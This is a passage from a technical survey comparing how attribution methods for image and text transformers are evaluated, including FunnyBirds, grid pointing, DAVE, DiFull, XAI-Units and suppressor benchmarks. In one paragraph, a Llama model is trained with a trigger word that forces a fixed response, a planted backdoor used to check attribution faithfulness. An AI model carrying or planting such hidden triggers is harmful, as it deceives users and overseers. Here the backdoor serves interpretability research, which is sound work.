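For the class test, Hesse and colleagues chose two other species that each shared two different parts with the bird in the picture, and checked whether the attribution for each species favoured the parts that species shared. Transformer Attribution did so 95% of the time, while Grad-CAM was close to the 50% expected by chance. The test doesn't work for Attention Rollout, which gives the same map for every class. Hesse and colleagues gave it a zero, which lowered its overall score to 0.52, against 0.86 for Transformer Attribution. Without the class test, the averages would be about 0.79 for Attention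 Rollout and 0.82 for Transformer Attribution.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) extends this kind of removal to ImageNet photographs and compares 23 attribution methods. It concludes that the sign of the scores matters more than researchers had assumed.

### Grids of photographs

The grid pointing game combines photographs of different classes into one image and computes an attribution for one of the classes. A good attribution should point to the matching photograph. On a two-by-two grid, a random attribution would point to the right photograph a quarter of the time.

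Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, used this test to compare a new method with both Transformer Attribution and AttnLRP. Like the methods that correct the gradient first, DAVE starts from the fact that each layer of a transformer applies a linear map that itself depends on the input. If $X$ contains the token vectors, $L(X)$ is that map and $B$ is a constant, the layer computes

$$F(X)=L(X)\,X+B$$

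For attention, $L(X)$ combines the attention weights with the step that computes the value vectors. When the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the product rule gives two terms:

$$DF(\delta)=L(X)\,\delta+\big(DL(\delta)\big)X$$

Wróbel and colleagues call $L(X)$ the effective transformation, which is what the layer does to this input. The other term, operator variation, describes how the map would change, for example because the attention weights shift. They argue that this term makes gradients unstable, so they discard it.

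Suppose a layer multiplies a single number $x=2$ by an attention weight of 0.5, and the weight falls at a rate of 0.4 per unit increase in $x$. The output is 1.0. The ordinary gradient is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so gradient times input gives −0.6. The effective transformation is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input gives 1.0, the actual output.

To compute the effective transformation of the whole network, a program holds the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisors constant during one backward pass, as CP-LRP does, along with the ratio of each feed-forward unit's output to its input, as AttnLRP does. This step therefore largely combines existing rules.

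The averaging that follows is new. The effective transformation still contains grid-like patterns that come from dividing the image into patches. DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adds slight noise, computes the transformation and rotates the result back. It averages 50 such results and multiplies the average by the image. With $W$ for the network's effective transformation, $\tau$ for the rotation and $\epsilon$ for the noise, the attribution is

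$$\text{DAVE}(X)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\,W\big(\tau(X+\epsilon)\big)\Big]\odot X$$

DAVE's attribution is therefore also a product of two terms, the input and a corrected, smoothed gradient. Wróbel and colleagues argue that the averaging restores the changes in attention that are consistent across nearby images and leaves out the unstable ones.

They tested four image transformers, including DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. The table gives grid-pointing scores as percentages:

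| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 29.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Transformer Attribution | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

Correcting the gradient seems to matter more than smoothing it. SmoothGrad did at most 1.6 points better than gradient times input, while DAVE did 18 to 36 points better. But AttnLRP was tested without DAVE's averaging over rotated images, so that averaging alone may explain the gap between them.

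In a more direct comparison, LeGrad, which uses attention gradients alone, scored 7 to 21 points below Transformer Attribution, which multiplies those gradients by relevance. The two methods also combine layers differently, so multiplication may not be the reason for the gap.

Wróbel and colleagues also measured how much of the attribution fell inside the labelled box around an object in ordinary photographs. Transformer Attribution did best on ViT-B, with 80.8% inside the box compared with 78.6% for DAVE, but DAVE led on the other three models by up to 2.6 points. DAVE also preserved the class probability best on ViT-B and DeiT-III-B when they removed the lowest-scored pixels first. On two B-cos transformers, which are designed to be easier to explain, DAVE beat the built-in explanations at grid pointing, scoring 84.0 against 79.7 on one and 88.4 against 87.7 on the other.

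### Why pointing at the object is not enough

Grid pointing counts only attribution to the matching photograph as correct, but the model's input is the whole grid. A zebra in one cell may raise or lower the score for "monkey", even though the monkey is in another cell. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a stricter test, DiFull, which processes each photograph separately and connects each class score only to chosen cells, so the other cells cannot affect that score.

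The two tests can give very different results. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), methods based on backpropagation did poorly on grid pointing when they scored the input itself, but almost perfectly on DiFull. Their poor grid scores may therefore have reflected real influence from the other photographs. The same could be true of gradient times input in the DAVE comparison, so its 30% doesn't prove it was unfaithful.

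Tests with a single object have other weaknesses. In their benchmark of 13 methods, Nishankar and colleagues replaced boxes with exact object outlines and found that Grad-CAM and similar methods had earned high pointing scores largely because the boxes were easy to hit.

The usual scoring rule can also favour coarse maps, such as those from attention-gradient products. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that the rule counts a hit if any of the highest-scored pixels lies on the object. A map that scores whole patches has hundreds of pixels tied for the highest score, while a pixel-level map usually has one. Averaging every map over the same 16-by-16-pixel squares brought the leading methods' scores closer together. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP and a version of LRP with the γ-rule then scored highest.

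### Models that follow a known rule

Researchers can be sure what a model uses if they set its weights themselves. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each follow one simple rule, then compared attributions with the correct scores. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better). The trained networks learned the same rules from data.

| Rule | Gradient times input, built | Integrated Gradients, built | Gradient times input, trained | Integrated Gradients, trained |
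|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| True if all inputs are true | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| True if any input is true | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.345 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.060 |

Gradient times input was exact for the weighted sum, as the theory predicts, but failed badly on some other rules. One failure occurs when an input is zero. A heart rate of zero is very important to a diagnosis, but multiplying it by any gradient gives zero. Attention-gradient products are less exposed to this problem than to cancellation, which can reduce the gradient itself to zero. Integrated Gradients did no better on that rule in the built network.

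The trained networks had much smaller errors on the rules where the product had failed worst. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients disappear. Results from a built network may therefore exaggerate how often a method fails in practice.

They also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. For the version that responded most reliably, removing each word in turn put all the attribution on the trigger, while Integrated Gradients put only 4% there on average. Removal had an advantage because deleting the trigger changes the response.

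Compiled transformers would allow a closer test of attention. A programmer writes a rule in RASP, a language designed around transformer operations, and a compiler converts it into weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 such programs. Because the programmer knows what each head does, a benchmark could check the scores of every attention link as well as those of the input tokens.

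*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) used these models to study internal mechanisms instead. It compiled two programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b". Both gave the same outputs for all 30 possible inputs of up to four tokens. The study then tested whether candidate directions in the model's internal vectors could predict the effect of removing the directions the compiler had used. The compiler's own directions predicted it almost perfectly, and other named directions had relative errors of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs of directions came within 0.009 to 0.058, so a close match alone doesn't prove that an explanation has found the real mechanism.

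### Suppressor variables

Some benchmarks plant a suppressor variable, a feature that should get no credit. It has no statistical connection with the label but helps the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal of 3 plus noise of 2, and $x_2$ contains only the noise. The model recovers the signal by computing $x_1-x_2=5-2=3$, though $x_2$ alone could not predict the signal.

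*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) faults gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for giving importance to such variables. *EXACT* (2024) provides a platform for measuring these false positives. But setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output from 3 to 5, so an attribution that gave it no score would be unfaithful to the model. Suppressor benchmarks therefore test whether an attribution identifies features related to the label, not whether it is faithful to the model. An attention-gradient product that scored a suppressor could be correct about what the model used.

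### Which products lack a planted test

Transformer Attribution is the most widely tested method, with results from FunnyBirds and grid pointing, but it multiplies gradients by relevance instead of attention. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) tested Grad-SAM, which does multiply gradients by attention weights, on grid pointing. None of the benchmarks described here tested Generic Attention Explainability, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, AttCAT, FocusViT or Grad-ELLM. XAI-Units includes an image transformer and a text transformer, but no method that multiplies attention by gradients. *GECOBench* (2024), which controls the gendered words in sentences given to BERT, includes gradient times input but no attention-based method.

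None of them compared attention, its gradient and their product on the same planted cue. The shortcut datasets would suit such a test because Bastings and colleagues have already verified that BERT uses the planted words, and Grad-SAM was designed for BERT.
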